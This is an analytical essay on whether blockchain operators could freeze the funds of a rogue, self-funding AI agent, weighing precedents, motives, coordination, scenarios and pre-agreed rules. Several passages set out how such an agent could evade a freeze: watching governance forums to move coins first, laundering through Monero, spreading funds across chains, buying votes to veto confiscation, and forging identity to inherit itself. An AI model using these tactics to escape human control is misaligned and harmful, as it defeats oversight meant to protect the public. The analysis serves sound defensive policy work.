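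Other parts of the Binance money moved much faster. *A pergunta de US$ 6 bilhões que o ataque à Binance trouxe* (2026), a column in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that Tether froze the stolen USDT 37 minutes after it reached the thieves' main wallet. By then the thieves had swapped about $670 million of the USDT for assets without an issuer, or roughly $18 million a minute. The stolen USDC arrived later, and Circle froze all $823 million of it three minutes after Tether acted, before the thieves had moved any.

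Either company could decide alone, but a public proposal to edit the ledger would warn the agent. Software monitoring governance forums could detect the proposal within seconds and send the coins to new addresses before anyone replied.

Large holdings are harder to exchange than to move. At the pace of their first swaps through THORChain, the Binance thieves would have needed another 21 hours to exchange their remaining ether, and investigators could have followed every transfer in the meantime. A freeze that operators kept updating could still catch part of such a sum.

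The agent's money may become untraceable if the agent converts it into a private currency. Within about a day, the thief in the $106 million case converted part of the money into Monero, a currency whose network hides transaction details. Monero's miners could not easily refuse payments from a particular person, because they can't see which payments those are.

Unlike a thief, who can leave stolen coins untouched for years, an agent that pays for its own servers has to keep spending, and each payment gives investigators another chance to find its address.

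### Motive

Most past interventions returned money to victims, but an agent paid by willing customers leaves no one to repay. A better precedent for that case is the freeze by Steem's original witnesses, who locked Steemit's stake because of what Justin Sun might do with it. But Sun threatened the witnesses' own positions and chain, whereas a rogue agent might threaten a hospital or a power grid without harming the network that carries its payments.

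A danger to everyone could give a community a stronger motive to act than any theft, though most of the benefit of preventing it would go to people outside the community. Suppose a freeze would lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The freeze would be worth $100 million to the world, but only $1 million to holders of ether if they would bear 1 per cent of the damage. A fall of less than a thousandth of a per cent in the price of ether would cost them more than that.

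People don't decide whether to act only by the price of a token, and the calculation means little if they fear for their lives. But it does show why operators might hope that someone else will act. They could reasonably say that the police should go to the company whose servers run the model.

Blockchain communities also want AI agents as customers. Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, notes that the internet company Cloudflare has released tools that let businesses charge AI agents in USDC, and that the trading app Robinhood has added agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A community that froze one agent might worry about driving others away. This worry is probably exaggerated, because Allen and colleagues find that AI agents' payments overwhelmingly use stablecoins, which the issuers can already freeze. Businesses that accept the risk of a freeze by an issuer are unlikely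 to leave over one well-explained freeze of a dangerous agent.

Some in the industry think it has been too trusting of AI agents. Ryan Kirkley, who runs the payments company Global Settlement Network, told a conference in August 2026 that people act as though agents "are always good", which he called a fatal flaw. The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026) quotes his reason, which is that hackers rarely bothered with a person who had $20,000, but an agent can go after everyone. His warning is about agents that people direct, so it gives little indication of whether he would support freezing one that nobody directs.

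An agent may also have supporters. In a work of design fiction, Hu and Fangting imagine agents that outlive their owners and run wild. They compare these agents to mustangs, which American law protects as heritage, and expect some people to defend the agents in the same way. People could also defend an agent for the more ordinary reason that they have money at stake. Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, a real experiment from 2024 in which agents issue their own tokens to pay their costs. Anyone who had bought such a token would probably lose money if the agent were frozen.

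People would fear the precedent at least as much as they did over the Parity wallets. Operators who freeze an address after a theft are punishing something it did, but if they froze an agent only because no person controlled it, they would be judging the address by who holds its key. Anonymous users could then wonder how to prove that they are people.

### Coordination

Relatively few operators produce most blocks, so agreement seems easier than the number of validators suggests. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that the ten largest proposers accounted for more than half of Ethereum's blocks from January 2020 to December 2023. The figure covers both miners and the validators who replaced them in 2022, and it is several years old. Large operators also run validators for customers, who could take their stake elsewhere if they disliked a freeze.

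Sanctions can lead operators to block the same actor without a vote. *Blockchain Transaction Censorship* (Wang, Xiong and Knottenbelt) describes how financial applications, miners and validators refused transactions linked to Tornado Cash after the US sanctioned it. On Ethereum, however, the refusals only delayed payments.

The agent can also use more than one network. Suppose it holds coins on ten, and each has a 90 per cent chance of freezing them. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten act is about 35 per cent. In practice the decisions would influence each other. Pressure might grow on the last few networks to join, or one network's operators might refuse because they wanted the business, as THORChain's income after the Bitget theft suggests.

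If a network split over whether to act, the agent would keep its coins on the chain that did not. Bitcoin and Ethereum Classic show that a large market can exist on networks whose communities strongly oppose taking anyone's coins.

Partial action can still hurt the agent. Hu and Fangting call this quarantine, and their examples are websites that stop listing the agent, issuers that freeze its stablecoins and data services that refuse to supply it. An agent with a fortune on an obscure network must still find someone there who sells computing, or someone who will swap its tokens. But outsiders can undo part of the quarantine. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* acknowledges that nothing stops them from sending more money to a malicious agent that has run out.

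#### An agent that buys votes

An agent with money could also oppose the measure by buying votes, as someone did on Neutron. Allen and colleagues list vote buying and voter apathy among the known weaknesses of organisations governed by token holders, and outvoting the other side costs less when turnout is low.

Suppose token holders vote on whether to take an agent's coins, and the rules let more than a third of the votes cast veto a proposal. Tokens worth $30 million are eligible to vote, but their owners cast only $9 million worth, all in favour. The agent can veto the proposal by voting against it with just over $4.5 million of tokens, because that is more than a third of the roughly $13.5 million then cast. If the price holds, the agent can recover its money by selling the tokens after the vote, which it couldn't do with a bribe.

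The agent could hide the purchase by spreading the tokens over many addresses. It could also rent votes from other holders or deposit tokens with validators who needed its business.

This protects the agent only where operators wait for a vote. Steem's witnesses froze Steemit's stake without first holding a vote, and the Cosmos Hub's validators arranged a confiscation while the chain was down. Validators who distrusted the result of a vote could freeze the agent first and argue about it later. They would be overruling their own token holders because they believed that an AI had bought the election, and losing factions would have reason to make the same claim in ordinary elections.

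### Three scenarios

| | Stole funds on a small chain | Earns lawfully on Ethereum | Governments tie it to mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Stolen coins mark the address | Weak, unless the agent advertises itself | Depends on evidence the governments can publish |
| Time | Minutes or hours | Long, until someone proposes action | Short, once they name the agent |
| Motive | Victims want repayment | Almost none | Stronger than in any past case |
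| Coordination | A few operators | Validators with most of the stake | Easy for issuers, uncertain on Ethereum |
| Likely result | A freeze of whatever is left | No action | Issuers and some smaller networks act |

Suppose an AI agent exploits a flaw in a lending application on a small chain and takes $5 million. The operators would probably treat it like any other thief, and might never learn that no person was behind it.

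The argument from precedent is strongest here. But the precedents suggest that much of the money would escape, as more than a quarter of the money stolen from Cetus did. An agent may move funds faster than a human thief, since TRM Labs says agents can split funds, choose bridges and swap tokens in seconds.

**The lawful earner on Ethereum.** Suppose an agent sells market research for ether, pays for its own server and harms no one, and that its former owner has died. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al.) describes such self-supporting systems as a near-term possibility.

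Validators would have little reason to block the agent, and most people who value Ethereum's neutrality would object if they tried. A regulator would also struggle to stop it. Allen and colleagues note that financial law applies to the operator of a service, and it is unclear who that would be if no person directs the payments.

Leaving the agent alone may well be the right decision. It is a risk because no one controls it, but so far it has only sold research. If it later turns dangerous, it will be harder to act against because it will have had months to save money and spread it around.

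If an agent had helped to cause thousands of deaths and several governments published a list of its addresses, stablecoin issuers would probably freeze the stablecoins it held within the hour, and exchanges would refuse its deposits. Small networks with a working blacklist could block the addresses the same day.

Courts could add to the pressure even without a defendant. After the Binance theft, a judge in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide order against "persons unknown" to freeze up to $6.5 billion. Exame's columnist observes that a judge cannot freeze the coins and can only order someone else to do it. An AI is not a legal person, so lawyers might have to address an order to those who hold or process the assets instead.

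It is much harder to predict whether Ethereum's validators would reject blocks containing the agent's payments. They did not reject blocks over Tornado Cash or the FBI's list of Binance addresses. But those cases involved money, and validators who did nothing about a theft from an exchange might respond differently to mass murder. Many would also fear prosecution if they processed the payments.

Governments might disagree about who was responsible, as North Korea disputed the FBI's account of the Binance theft. They might also keep their best evidence secret. Validators in one country would then have to trust a foreign intelligence service, perhaps over their own government. This scenario is the most likely to break Ethereum's norm against freezes, but it has no close precedent, so the argument from precedent is weakest here.

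### Rules agreed in advance

Communities could write rules for such cases before they know whose coins are at stake. This would answer the complaint that people learned the criteria for the Gnosis Chain fork only afterwards. They would have to decide at least what counts as evidence, how long a freeze lasts and how an owner can appeal.

The hardest choice about evidence is whether to require proof that an AI holds the key, since that is the hardest fact to establish. A rule that required only serious harm linked to an address would be easier to apply and would treat people and AI systems alike. But it would also create a general power to freeze anyone, which communities such as Ethereum's have refused to do.

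Automatic detection would not be reliable enough by itself. Suppose ten of a million addresses belong to rogue agents. A tool catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others:

| | Addresses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents | 10 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Investigators could use a tool like this to decide where to look, but if operators froze every address it flagged, more than 99 per cent of the addresses they froze would belong to innocent users.

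An expiry date limits the damage from such mistakes. A freeze could lapse after 30 days unless the operators renewed it and published new reasons. Steem's witnesses set no end date for their freeze, so nobody had to justify keeping it. But expiry can also remove protection that is still needed. Balancer's emergency pause had lapsed on the pools that the attacker drained. An agent could wait out the 30 days, though it would have to pay for its server with other money during that time.

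Appeals are difficult because a signature proves only that whoever is appealing has the key. The owner might have to appear before a reviewer, but that would be dangerous for a dissident who uses cryptocurrency to avoid a government's attention, and an agent could pay somebody to appear in its place.

Hu and Fangting explore this in a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, which requires every AI agent to have a human owner and an heir. In their story, attackers forge proof of an owner's death to inherit valuable agents. The designers add more witnesses and waiting periods, and one of them complains that "every fix adds a registrar, a notary, a court". Finally, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the checks and inherits itself. The story shows how each safeguard creates something new to forge, though it isn't evidence of what agents can do now. The standard binds only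 agents that choose to follow it, so a rogue agent could ignore it.

A different approach is to make agents prove their authority before they act. The Advanced AI Society, a group led by Tricia Wang, is developing a "proof of control" standard, and Roberts reports that the Linux Foundation hosts the first version. Services could refuse an agent that lacked the proof, so nobody would need to fork a chain to stop it. Marino and Juels suggest that stablecoin companies could ask for biometric evidence of human approval when a payment looks unusual. If services began to demand proof from everyone, either method could shut out people who can't or won't identify themselves.

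The risk of misuse against people is serious. A government could describe an opponent's wallet as an AI agent's, keep its evidence secret and leave the owner to prove otherwise. Operators who had installed the software for use against AI agents would find it harder to refuse, because they could no longer say they were unable to comply. A court could threaten them with prison for disobeying an order that nobody could have carried out without the software.

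Two further limits would reduce the temptation. The rule could forbid operators from moving frozen coins, so that nobody who voted for a freeze could receive them and a mistake would be easy to reverse. It could also require operators to publish every address on the list, so that outsiders could check for addresses that have nothing to do with AI. Publishing the list before the freeze would warn the agent, so operators would have to publish it just after the freeze took effect, and users would have to trust them for those first few minutes.
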